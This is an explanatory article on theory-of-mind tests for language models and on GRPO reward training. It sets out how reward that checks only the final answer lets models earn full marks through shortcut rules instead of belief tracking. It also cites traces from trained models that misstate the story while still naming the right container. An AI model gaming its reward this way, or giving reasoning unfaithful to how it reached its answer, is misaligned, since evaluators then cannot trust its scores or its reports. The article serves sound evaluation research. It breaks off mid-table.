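# Belief tracking and answer shortcuts in language models trained by reward on theory-of-mind questions

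## What tracking who saw what involves, and what reward training rewards

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and soon in young children. Computer scientists later adopted their method of telling a short story and asking what a character believes, and applied it to language models. From April 2025 several groups trained models on such stories by reward. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the texts that ended in correct answers more likely. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found that scores rose steeply at every model size they tried, while the smaller models almost stopped writing out their reasoning. Researchers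 disagree about what such scores mean. The models may have learned to work out who saw what, or regularities in how the stories are constructed, or both. On many stories, both methods give the same answer.

The classic test is a story about a marble. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted this out with dolls for children in 1985, adapting an earlier puppet story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. The right answer is the basket, because Sally holds a false belief, which is a belief a character still holds after the facts have changed without the character seeing it. The test is informative because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by pointing to wherever the marble was, without considering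 what Sally believed.

Researchers grade these questions by order, the number of minds nested in them. A plain question of fact, such as where the marble really is, is order zero. "Where will Sally look?" is first-order, even though it has no word like "think", because answering it requires tracking what Sally believes. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives "I think you believe that she knows" as an example of a third-order statement. Most early tests for language models stopped at the second order. The *HI-TOM* dataset (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) goes up to the fourth, with questions of the form "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?"

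### One scene, tracked by hand

The stories in Hi-ToM, He and colleagues' dataset, are templated. A script picks a room, an object, some containers and five people from fixed lists and inserts them into fixed sentence patterns. Everyone enters the room, then each person in turn either moves the object or leaves it alone, and goes out before the next person acts.

Lu and colleagues print one of these stories in their appendix. In the first scene, Olivia, Chloe, Oliver, Lily and Avery enter a playroom, where a tangerine is in a blue crate. Olivia moves it to a blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves, then Oliver. Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves. Avery, now alone, moves it back to the blue crate and leaves. The script picks the containers at random. Avery also loses his watch and Lily likes a blue treasure chest, but neither detail affects the tangerine.

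Belief tracking means working out an answer from what each character saw and did not see. To help with this, Lu and colleagues instructed their models during reward training to assume that a person witnesses everything that happens in a room before leaving it, and that one person can infer another's mental state only if the two have shared a room or communicated.

| Person, in order of leaving | Moves the tangerine to | Last saw it in |
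|---|---|---|
| Olivia | blue pantry | blue pantry |
| Chloe | (no move) | blue pantry |
| Oliver | (no move) | blue pantry |
| Lily | red bottle | red bottle |
| Avery | blue crate | blue crate |

The right-hand column answers every first-order question. Only Avery is right about where the tangerine is; the other four have false beliefs.

The answer to "Where does Avery think Lily thinks the tangerine is?" is the red bottle. Avery was in the room when Lily put it there and walked out, so he knows what she last saw. He moved it after she left, so his move cannot have changed her mind. The answer to "Where does Lily think Avery thinks the tangerine is?" is also the red bottle, because Lily saw Avery watching while she moved it and saw nothing after that. This answer depends on the dataset's convention that people believe nothing changed after they left the room. A real Lily, knowing that she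 had left Avery alone with the tangerine, might well wonder whether he had moved it.

The two cases have the same shape. Write L(t) for the tangerine's location at moment t, and d(P) for the moment at which person P leaves. P's own belief is then L(d(P)). For what Q thinks P thinks, suppose P left first: Q watched P go, and the answer is L(d(P)). Suppose instead that Q left first: Q knows only what the two of them saw together up to that point, and the answer is L(d(Q)). Either way it is the location at the earlier of the two departures. Put a third person around the outside and the same argument runs again with one more departure to compare, and so on to any depth:

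what P₁ thinks P₂ thinks … Pₙ thinks = L(min(d(P₁), d(P₂), …, d(Pₙ)))

In a scene of this kind, a nested belief places the object where it was at the first departure by anyone named in the question. This first-departure rule correctly answers the question that Lu and colleagues print with the story, "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Of those four, Chloe leaves first, when the tangerine is in the blue pantry, which is the printed answer.

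The full story has two more scenes, in which some of the group return and move the tangerine. These scenes don't affect the fourth-order question, because the chain of beliefs includes Chloe, who never returns to the playroom. They do change what Avery thinks Lily thinks. In the third scene, Lily puts the tangerine in a green suitcase and leaves while Avery is still in the room, so by the end of the story Avery thinks Lily thinks it is in the suitcase, and the red bottle is the right answer only for the first scene.

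The derivation works only if everyone enters together, nobody returns, and nobody talks about the object afterwards. Half of the stories in Hi-ToM deliberately break the last condition by having characters make claims to each other once they are outside. Under the dataset's stated convention, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. In an example from He and colleagues, Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase and leaves before anyone else. At the end, Aiden, who left after her, publicly claims that the pear is in a blue drawer. By the convention, Emma now believes it is in the blue drawer, but the first-departure rule still gives the blue suitcase. The answer key is correct here because the script that writes it keeps a table of every character's beliefs at every order.

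### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on a dataset without using what the characters saw. A simple example is "pick the last container named." On the first scene of the tangerine story, this rule gives blue crate for both nested questions and is wrong both times. On the whole story, it gives green suitcase, which is where Avery thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is. The rule is right whenever everyone in the question was present for the last move, so its accuracy on a dataset depends on how often the script generates such stories.

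To guard against shortcuts, He and colleagues added distractor sentences that mention irrelevant containers, and they report that the correct answers fall fairly evenly across the four quarters of their stories. These precautions make the last-container rule less effective but don't affect the first-departure rule, which can pick a container anywhere in the text. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, later measured how well simple rules perform on eight theory-of-mind datasets, including Hi-ToM.

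The first-departure rule is hard to classify as either belief tracking or a shortcut. In a single scene without claims, it is a correct summary of belief tracking, because departures determine who saw what. But a model could apply it without keeping a record of anyone's view, by finding the earliest sentence in which someone from the question leaves and then looking back to the last sentence that places the object. These steps are the same for a first-order question as for a fourth-order one.

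A cruder rule ignores the question and always answers with the object's location when the first person leaves. In a single scene with five people, a fourth-order question names four of them. The first to leave is among those four in at least 80% of cases, and the rule is then right. If each person moves the object half the time, the rule is right in about 90% of cases, because it also works when the question omits the first person to leave but the second did not move the object. The same rule answers only about two in five first-order questions correctly. On this template, deeper nesting therefore makes guessing easier, even though it makes questions harder for human readers.

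### What the reward pays for

In these studies, reward training is reinforcement learning in which a fixed program scores the final answer and its format. The model writes a reasoning trace, the text before its final answer, inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another. In Lu and colleagues' study, the program gives +1 if the markers are in place and −1 if they are not. It then gives +2 if the format is correct and the answer matches the key, and −2 otherwise. The total is therefore 3 for a correct answer in the right format, −1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −3 for any answer in a broken format, even a correct one.

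The algorithm that turns these totals into learning is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the April 2025 study, and the program scores each one. GRPO then compares each score with the rest of its group. The advantage of an answer is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

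Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and the other 12 are wrong but well formatted. The rewards are four 3s and twelve −1s. The mean is (12 − 12)/16 = 0. The variance is (4 × 9 + 12 × 1)/16 = 3, so the standard deviation is 1.73. Each right answer has an advantage of 3/1.73 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1/1.73 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the four texts with right answers and lowers the probability of the other twelve.

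When every answer is well formatted and a share p of the group is right, a right answer has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). These values don't depend on the size of the rewards, which is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' report that the scale made no significant difference. They used rewards of 1 and 0, where Lu and colleagues used 2 and −2. A right answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right. If only one answer out of 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, but if 15 are right, each has only +0.26. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model a great deal, however the model reached the answer. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

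The update itself works with the ratio ρ between an answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. For each answer GRPO maximises

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. The bounds restrain the size of a step: once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as probable as before, making it more probable still gains nothing further. The full objective also subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from the original model. Zhong and colleagues set β to zero for their text models.

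"Answer" in that formula means the whole output, including the trace. Training therefore makes the trace more or less probable along with the container named at the end, but the advantage doesn't depend on what the trace says. A trace can misreport the story and still be part of an output that earns a reward of 3. Lu and colleagues give an example from a reward-trained model with 3 billion parameters. Emily and Ava are in a dining room with a pumpkin in a basket. Ava leaves, and Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will search. The model wrongly wrote that the story has no other mention of the pumpkin's relocation, but correctly answered "basket". Another of their models, with half a billion parameters, copied the placeholder words from its instructions into the space for reasoning and then named the correct container for a fourth-order question. During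 training, outputs like these would have had the same advantage as outputs that carefully explained who left when.

Reward training can still favour sound reasoning, but only to the extent that such reasoning produces right answers more often than whatever else the model writes. In a group of 16 traces, for example, 8 might track beliefs, with 6 of them reaching the right answer, while the other 8 guess and 2 are right. Half the group is right, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The tracking traces then average +0.5 and the guessing traces −0.5, and over many questions tracking should become more common. If the other 8 traces instead use a shortcut that is also right 6 times in 8, both kinds average zero and training favours neither. If the shortcut is right more often than the model's attempts at tracking, which is easy to imagine for a small model on questions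 that nest beliefs four minds deep, training favours the shortcut.

How much this matters depends on the training stories. Lu and colleagues trained on 3,200 questions in two passes, sampling 16 answers per question in each pass. Each of the roughly 102,000 sampled outputs received one of three reward values, and these rewards are the only information about theory of mind that the training adds. If a short rule produces the answers in the key, the rewards don't penalize using it.

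The natural comparison for reward training is answer-only fine-tuning, which the papers call SFT. The model gets the story and the question, and supervised training directly raises the probability of the correct answer, without sampling the model's own attempts or using any written reasoning. Both methods use the same information, the right container for each story, and neither shows the model a worked example of belief tracking. Zhong and colleagues chose this baseline for that reason, and they point out that supervised training on written-out reasoning would be a stronger one, though somebody would have to supply the reasoning. If answer-only fine-tuning matches reward training on a test, the test did not require written reasoning. The scores don't show whether the model tracked beliefs without writing them down.

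### Telling a rule from belief tracking

After reward training, a model's answers may depend on what each character saw, or on some other rule that gives the same answers on the training stories. A rule that agrees with belief tracking on every story in a dataset earns the same reward in training and the same score in testing. Testing on new stories from the same script does not help, because the rule fits those too. Answers can distinguish the rule from belief tracking only on stories where the two disagree, so someone has to find or write such stories.

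A counterfactual rewrite is a minimal edit to a story that changes the correct answer. If Lily stays in the tangerine scene until Avery has moved the tangerine, she sees it go back into the blue crate, and the answer to "Avery thinks Lily thinks" changes from red bottle to blue crate. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer too. A model that picks the last container named answers blue crate both times, which is wrong before the edit and right after it, so a test has to score both versions together.

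This edit does not expose the first-departure rule, because it changes that rule's answer in the same way it changes the belief-tracking answer. Detecting the rule requires a character who learns something after leaving the room. For example, Chloe could leave, peek through the window while Lily moves the tangerine, and then walk away before Avery moves it back.

| Scene | Question: where is the tangerine, according to … | Belief tracking | First departure | Last container named |
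|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | Avery on Lily | red bottle | red bottle | blue crate |
| As printed | Oliver on Chloe on Lily on Avery | blue pantry | blue pantry | blue crate |
| Lily stays for Avery's move | Avery on Lily | blue crate | blue crate | blue crate |
| Chloe peeks at Lily's move | Chloe | red bottle | blue pantry | blue crate |

Only the last row has three different answers. ExploreToM, another machine-generated dataset from which Lu and colleagues took part of their training questions, does include stories in which someone secretly witnesses a single move. A good score on those stories would be evidence that a model isn't using the first-departure rule, but the model could still be using another rule that happens to fit ExploreToM's stories.

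## 2018 to 2024: story tests, and the small changes that broke models' answers

In 2018 Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a script that generated short stories with questions, based on the Sally-Anne test. Le, Boureau and Nickel argued in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019) that a model could solve the existing tests without theory of mind, because the answers followed regularities in the data. For example, He and colleagues later observed that the right answer in the 2018 stories was always one of the last two containers.

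ToMi, the replacement by Le and colleagues, also builds its stories from templates. As the program writes each story, a component called an oracle records every character's beliefs and classifies the story. The program generates and discards stories until it has equal numbers of three kinds: those where the character's belief is true, those where it is false, and those where one character is wrong about another's belief. It also adds people and sentences unrelated to the object.

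In one ToMi story, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall. The boots are in a bathtub. Jackson leaves for the dining room, and Chloe moves the boots to a pantry. The questions are where the boots were at the beginning, where they are now, where Chloe will look for them (the pantry) and where Chloe thinks Jackson will look (the bathtub). The last is a second-order question, the highest order in ToMi. With only two containers to choose from, a random guess is right half the time, which is the chance level *TimeToM* (2024) gives.

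*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) corrected some mislabelled second-order questions in the answer key. It also added sentences saying where each container is, because people were guessing the locations from common sense and sometimes disagreeing with the key. The boots story also doesn't say that the bathtub is in the hall, so a reader who assumes that bathtubs are in bathrooms may doubt that either character saw the boots there.

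### Editing the false-belief story

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small edits to Kosinski's stories. Like Kosinski, he gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks that the cat is in the", and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word.

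In the original story, John, Mark, a cat, a box and a basket are in a room. John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to the box. The correct answer is that John thinks the cat is in the basket, and GPT-3.5 assigned "basket" a probability of 98%.

In the altered story, John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a transparent plastic box and a glass chest. John puts the cat in the chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work. John comes home and enters the room, not knowing what happened there while he was out.

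The right answer is now the box, because John can see the cat through the plastic. GPT-3.5 gave 94% to the chest and 0% to the box. The error persisted when Ullman tried a version in which John looks carefully around the room, which addresses the possibility that John still believes the cat is in the chest for the second or so before he looks.

He made eight such edits, four to this story and four to one about a bag of popcorn with a misleading label.

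| Original story | Edit | Right answer after the edit | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | The bag is clear plastic | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| | Sam cannot read | not chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
| | A friend she believes told her it holds popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
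| Mark moves the cat from basket to box while John is out | The containers are transparent | box | chest, 94% |
| | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | box | basket, 97% |
| | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
| | The question is about Mark | box | basket, 99% |

Ullman also asked each question a second way, with less uniform results. When the sentence was about which snack Sam loves eating, the model answered correctly for the transparent bag, giving popcorn a probability of 58%. Asked where Mark will look for the cat, it gave the basket 54% and the box 43%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on the snack sentence too, which Ullman later traced to a stray double space in the prompt. If an extra space can change the answer, a single item is weak evidence either way.

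Ullman nevertheless argued that a high average score should not excuse failures of this kind. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, its average is above 99%, but it has not learned to multiply.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested the same doubt more widely in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, using 15 models and six tasks. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.) They also turned Ullman's edits into a 183-item dataset, which contains Kosinski's original false-belief stories, versions of the popcorn-type stories with accurate labels, and up to four edited versions of each original.

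GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories. It scored 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, 68.8% when the question was about a different person in the story, and 0% when the containers were transparent or "in" was changed to "on". The older text-davinci-002 had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two edits, so OpenAI's newer models had improved on the original story while getting worse on its variants. There are only 73 items of this type, so each category is small. But repeated runs gave similar results, and a model guessing between the two containers would have been right some of the time.

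ChatGPT also failed a plainer case, in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie never leaves the room, but ChatGPT answered that she would look in box A because she had not seen the move. Shapira and colleagues offer reporting bias as a partial explanation for errors like this. People seldom write about the obvious, such as a character who knows where her ring is, so a model trained on human writing leans towards the surprising continuation. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 scored 46%, close to chance, on ToMi's false-belief questions, where the surprising answer is the right one.

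In the survey by Shapira and colleagues, models tended to score best on the oldest datasets. Newer datasets may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the models' training data. To check for this, the researchers compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on the public test questions of one social-reasoning dataset with their scores on its secret test questions. They found no significant difference and called the result inconclusive.

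For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 items from scratch to avoid wording that models might have memorised. GPT-4 trailed people by about ten points overall but outscored them on the false-belief task. Chen and colleagues think this is because existing collections contain many false-belief stories, which follow strict templates. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises the same worry about memorised wording for a 2024 result in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks. All of these scores come from models of 2022 to 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

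### Tracking beliefs from outside the model

Some researchers tried to add belief tracking to language models without retraining them. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* introduced SymbolicToM, a program that runs alongside the language model. It keeps a belief graph, a record of where people and objects are believed to be, for each character and for each chain of characters, such as what Chloe thinks Jackson thinks. After each sentence of the story, the program works out who witnessed the event and updates only the graphs of those witnesses. The graph of what Chloe thinks Jackson thinks changes only when both of them were there.

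When a question comes in, the program picks the matching graph, retrieves the story sentences it is based on, and rewrites the question as a simple factual one. The model sees only those sentences and the new question. In the boots example, the graph of what Chloe thinks Jackson believes stops when Jackson leaves the hall. The model therefore reads that the boots are in the bathtub and can answer "Where are the boots?" without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

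*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* reports that the memory its program needs grows exponentially with the order of belief, and its experiments stop at the second order. With five characters, and counting only chains in which nobody appears twice, the program needs 5 first-order and 20 second-order graphs. Extending it to the fourth order, which Hi-ToM's questions reach, would raise the total from 25 to 205.

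SimToM, from *Think Twice* (2023), uses two prompts and no graphs. With the first, the model reduces the story to the events that a named character knows about. With the second, it answers the question from that filtered story. The model itself determines who saw what, so a filtering mistake carries over into the answer.

Both methods track beliefs explicitly by listing what one character has witnessed and answering from that list alone, so anyone can check the list against the story. Ullman's edits could still break either method. SymbolicToM uses rules for particular kinds of sentence, so someone would have to add a rule that a person entering a room sees into its glass containers. With SimToM, the model would have to include in John's list that he sees the cat, an inference GPT-3.5 seemed not to make.

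### Harder stories, from scripts and from other models

He and colleagues built Hi-ToM partly to fix a weakness of ToMi, whose answers were always the object's first or last location. In Hi-ToM, false claims can lead a character to believe the object is somewhere it has never been. Each question also has 15 options, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), so random guessing would be right about 6.7% of the time.

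GPT-4 stayed below 60% in June 2023. On 59.8% of fourth-order questions, it gave the same answer as it had to the first-order question about the same story, although the two correct answers match only 22.2% of the time. When He and colleagues read the model's step-by-step answers, they found evidence that it often skipped levels of the question and answered an easier one. GPT-4 also did better when the right answer was the first or last container in the story.

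Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used untemplated dialogue instead of stories in *FANToM*, which came out in the same month as Hi-ToM. They objected that a story's narrator tends to reveal the answer with remarks like "Carlos did not see this", which people rarely make in conversation. They had an OpenAI model, davinci-003, write 256 conversations in which people leave and return. In one, Kailey goes for a coffee, the others discuss Linda's golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. The right answer to "What breed would Kailey think the dog is?" is that she doesn't know.

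The answer key is based on who was present. Each fact has a full answer, drawn from the part of the conversation the character missed, and a limited answer, drawn only from what she heard. The limited answer is correct. Paid annotators checked the two-option questions built from these pairs.

FANToM's other innovation was to ask about the same fact in six ways: a free answer, a choice of two, a list of everyone who could answer the question, a list of everyone who has the information, and a yes-or-no version of each list. Someone who has worked out who heard what should get all six right. Kim and colleagues call it illusory theory of mind when a model gets some right and others wrong. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on part of the dataset. It beat people on individual question types but fell well short of them when scored on consistency across types, which suggests caution about training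 on one format.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, raised a different objection to the older tests, that their characters have no reasons for what they do. Each of their 696 stories has two characters with preferences and personalities, one of whom moves an object for a reason. GPT-3.5 wrote 596 of the stories and GPT-4 wrote the other 100, which are longer. People revised the stories, and rewrote 17.8% of the drafts because the wording overlapped with the questions or gave away the answer. The prose doesn't follow a template, but every plot starts from a scene taken from ToMi and has the same three-paragraph outline, with a mover and an observer.

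Some OpenToM questions ask for a location, and others ask how a character would feel about an object being moved. Human annotators supplied some of the answers, and the rest came from hand-written logical rules. GPT-4 scored 0.64 out of 1 on whether the observer thinks the object is still where it started, while people scored 0.99. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.98 on this question but only 0.75 on the second-order version.

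All these datasets were fixed once published, so models could catch up with them or train on them. In response, *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a generator that searches for stories a given model gets wrong. A language model proposes characters, rooms and objects that belong together. A program then assembles a plot from permitted actions, including entering, leaving, moving or altering an object, telling someone something, and watching in secret. Each action has hand-written rules for updating what every character believes, so the program produces the correct answers without a language model.

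To choose among possible plots, ExploreToM uses A\*, a standard search algorithm that extends the candidate with the lowest score first:

score = the target model's accuracy on the plot so far + α × (1 − share of sampled continuations that meet the user's conditions)

The conditions might be a certain number of people or important actions. If the target model answers 40% of the questions on an unfinished plot correctly, α is 0.5, and 8 of 10 random continuations meet the conditions, the score is 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A plot on which the model does worse would go to the front of the queue.

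At the end of ExploreToM's story generation, a language model can rewrite the templated plot as natural prose, with another model checking after each step that the characters' beliefs still match the plot. Sclar and colleagues train models on the prose versions, which are largely untemplated, and test them on the templated plots because those are more reliable.

On ExploreToM's hardest settings, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%, counting only first-order questions. Because the search chose stories that the model failed, these scores show how badly a model can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail on a typical story.

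Sclar and colleagues also wanted training data. They argue that methods like SimToM help on benchmarks but don't transfer readily to applications that need their own special prompting, and that earlier datasets were too small or too scripted to train on. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ExploreToM stories raised its ToMi score by 27 points. The improvement depended on including stories that require theory of mind, which randomly generated stories rarely do.

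*ToMATO* (2025) returned to dialogue. Copies of Llama 3 70B play characters with assigned personality traits and write down their private thoughts as they talk. Those thoughts determine the correct answers to four-option questions about belief, intention, desire, emotion and knowledge. This is the least rigorous answer key of the six, because it depends on the model writing thoughts that make sense for the character, whereas the scripts compute beliefs from events.

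| Dataset | Who or what wrote the stories | Question format | Highest order | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, 2019 | script (templated) | two containers | second | program tracking beliefs |
| Hi-ToM, 2023 | script (templated) | 15 options | fourth | program tracking beliefs |
| FANToM, 2023 | davinci-003 (untemplated dialogue) | free answer, choice of two, lists, yes/no | second | who was present, checked by annotators |
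| OpenToM, 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, revised by people (untemplated) | two or three options | second | annotators and logical rules |
| ExploreToM, 2024 | program for the plot, language model for optional prose (both) | yes/no, or name an object, container or room | second | program tracking beliefs |
| ToMATO, 2025 | role-playing Llama 3 (untemplated dialogue) | four options | second | the role-players' written thoughts |

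Most of these datasets are still in use. *Jev-ToM* (2026) combines nine datasets, including five of the six in the table, into one evaluation of 11,117 questions.

### What a failed edit can show

When a model answers the original cat story correctly but the transparent version wrongly, its correct answer did not come from a general method of working out who knows what, because such a method would also have handled the glass. The wrong answer doesn't show which part of the method was missing. Ullman wrote that failure on the version that changes "in" to "on" might lie in theory of mind, scene understanding, or relational reasoning.

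Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, followed this up by changing the transparent-container item one step at a time, each step testing a different hypothesis about why models fail. They concluded that the models often did not make the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. A model with that gap could be tracking beliefs properly but from the false premise that John has not seen the cat. A model that recognises the outline of the Sally-Anne story and names the first container would also answer "chest". A tester can help tell these explanations apart by asking, for example, whether John can see the cat when he walks in. If the model answers yes and still answers "chest", the error does not come from misreading the scene.

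A wrong answer to Ullman's question about Mark is harder to explain as misreading, because the story has no glass in it and Mark moved the cat himself. But the story also says that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, and a model may have given that sentence too much weight. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that because developers train chat models to be cooperative, the models may treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

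Passing results are also hard to interpret. Ullman chose not to publish a systematic generator of variations because a later model could train on its output and pass without anyone learning what the model had acquired. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for the examples he had already printed.

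## April and May 2025: reward training raises scores and small models stop writing out their reasoning

Other researchers did publish their story generators, and in April 2025 Lu and colleagues trained models on stories from two of them, ExploreToM and a script in the style of Hi-ToM. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They also trained 7B-1M, a variant of the 7-billion-parameter model that accepts up to a million tokens (words or word fragments) of input.

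The 3,200 training questions ranged from zeroth to third order. Lu and colleagues kept fourth-order questions for testing, to see whether what the models learned would extend beyond the depth they had trained on.

| Model | Test | Before training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | fourth-order questions | 23.83% | 85.83% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Hi-ToM | 40.67% | 79.17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B-1M | fourth-order questions | 17.83% | 94.50% |
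| GPT-4o | fourth-order questions | 46.17% | (not trained) |

Before training, the Qwen models scored close to chance on the fourth-order questions. In the tangerine story, for example, the tangerine passes through five containers, so a random pick among them would be right 20% of the time. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/600, which suggests that each test had 600 questions. If so, the sampling error is about one or two points, far smaller than the gains.

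The comparison with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main commercial model for much of 2024, favors the trained models. Hi-ToM's answer key depends on conventions that a newcomer could not guess, such as the rule that a listener trusts a speaker who left the room after the listener did. The benchmark attaches four such assumptions to each story. Lu and colleagues kept two of them in their training instructions but gave the untrained models none, because the assumptions had not raised those models' scores and had sometimes lowered them. The trained models could also learn how the datasets handle such cases from 3,200 training questions, and GPT-4o had no such practice. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the datasets' rules.

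### Traces after training

The 1.5B model's Hi-ToM score nearly doubled while its responses became 88.4% shorter. The 7B models' responses kept their length. Lu and colleagues use the term "reasoning collapse" for the pattern in the smaller models, where reasoning traces shorten sharply while accuracy rises.

The paper prints what four of the trained models wrote about the same story. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a TV room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves. William puts it back in the red envelope and leaves. Later Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The right answer is the red envelope, because Ella last saw it there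 and Gracie doesn't know about the private conversation.

| Reward-trained model | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | the placeholder words from its instructions | red envelope |
| 1.5B | one sentence, that Gracie thinks Ella thinks it is in the blue bathtub | blue bathtub |
| 3B | three sentences, including the false claim that Benjamin last saw it in the red envelope | red envelope |
| 7B-1M | each move and departure in order, and a remark that the private conversation does not change what the others believe | red envelope |

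Only the 7B-1M trace resembles belief tracking. The 1.5B model's wrong answer is the last container named in the story. It is also what Ella believes after Benjamin speaks to her, so the model may have answered the first-order question instead. The three right answers are weak evidence of how the models reasoned, because the tomato starts and ends in the red envelope and a model could give that answer without considering Ella.

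The largest model's traces also contain errors. In the pumpkin story, Ava leaves the dining room and goes to the study before Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The 7B-1M model wrote that Ava entered the study after the move, reasoned from what Emily herself knew, and wrongly answered "bottle". The 3B model overlooked the move but got that question right. In another story, Abigail, Amelia and Kayla are in a backstage tent and nobody leaves. The 7B-1M model wrote that Abigail left before Kayla entered, then in the next sentence that she never left. It still answered correctly that Abigail expects Kayla to look for a backpack in the tent, the only room the story mentions.

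*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) includes similar traces from its own reward-trained Qwen2.5 models. In one Hi-ToM story, Jackson leaves a cellar while the corn is in a blue treasure chest. Charlotte then moves it to a green crate in front of Benjamin. The models were asked where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is. The 0.5B model's whole trace was that Jackson thought Benjamin thought the corn was in the blue treasure chest, which is the question with the correct answer filled in. The 14B model also answered correctly, but in a full paragraph that wrongly has Benjamin entering after the move, although he had been in the cellar from the start.

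### Why traces might shorten

GRPO's advantage does not depend on the length of an answer, but training favours short traces if they name the right container more often. This might happen with a small model, because each extra sentence about who left when could introduce a mistake that changes the answer. A longer output also has more chances to break the required format, which lowers the reward more than a wrong answer does.

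Shortening on its own is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that when Qwen models were trained by reward on general reasoning tasks, their responses became much shorter as they dropped repetitive text. Responses from Gemma models, Google's open family, started out very short and grew, because longer ones succeeded more often. The responses of Lu and colleagues' small models may have shortened partly because they dropped repetitive text too. This can't be true of the whole Qwen family, though, since the 7B models' responses did not shorten. Reward training also doesn't usually shorten responses. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that both reward training and supervised fine-tuning lengthened a model's responses, even to problems it could already solve.

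There is some evidence from Hi-ToM that the lost reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Oh and colleagues ran reward training twice on the same questions, once letting the models reason freely and once telling them to keep their reasoning to about one sentence. The instruction cut the average reasoning trace from about 69 tokens to about 26. The 7B model scored 44.4% with long traces and 46.1% with short ones, while the 0.5B model scored 11.1% and 10.6%, respectively. On a test of 180 questions, the difference is three questions for the 7B model and one for the 0.5B model.

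Lu and colleagues saw a similar change in their largest models. During training, a 7B model sometimes paused to recheck the order of events, much as models trained on mathematics do, but it no longer did this by the end. They thought this meant that their questions did not need such checking.

### Grading the traces

To measure quality as well as length, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade traces from 0 to 10 on two scales. Logical coherence measures whether the reasoning is consistent and easy to follow, and factual alignment measures whether it matches the story. The combined score is the sum of the two divided by 20.

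| Model | Logical coherence | Factual alignment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 4.70 | 3.75 | 0.423 |
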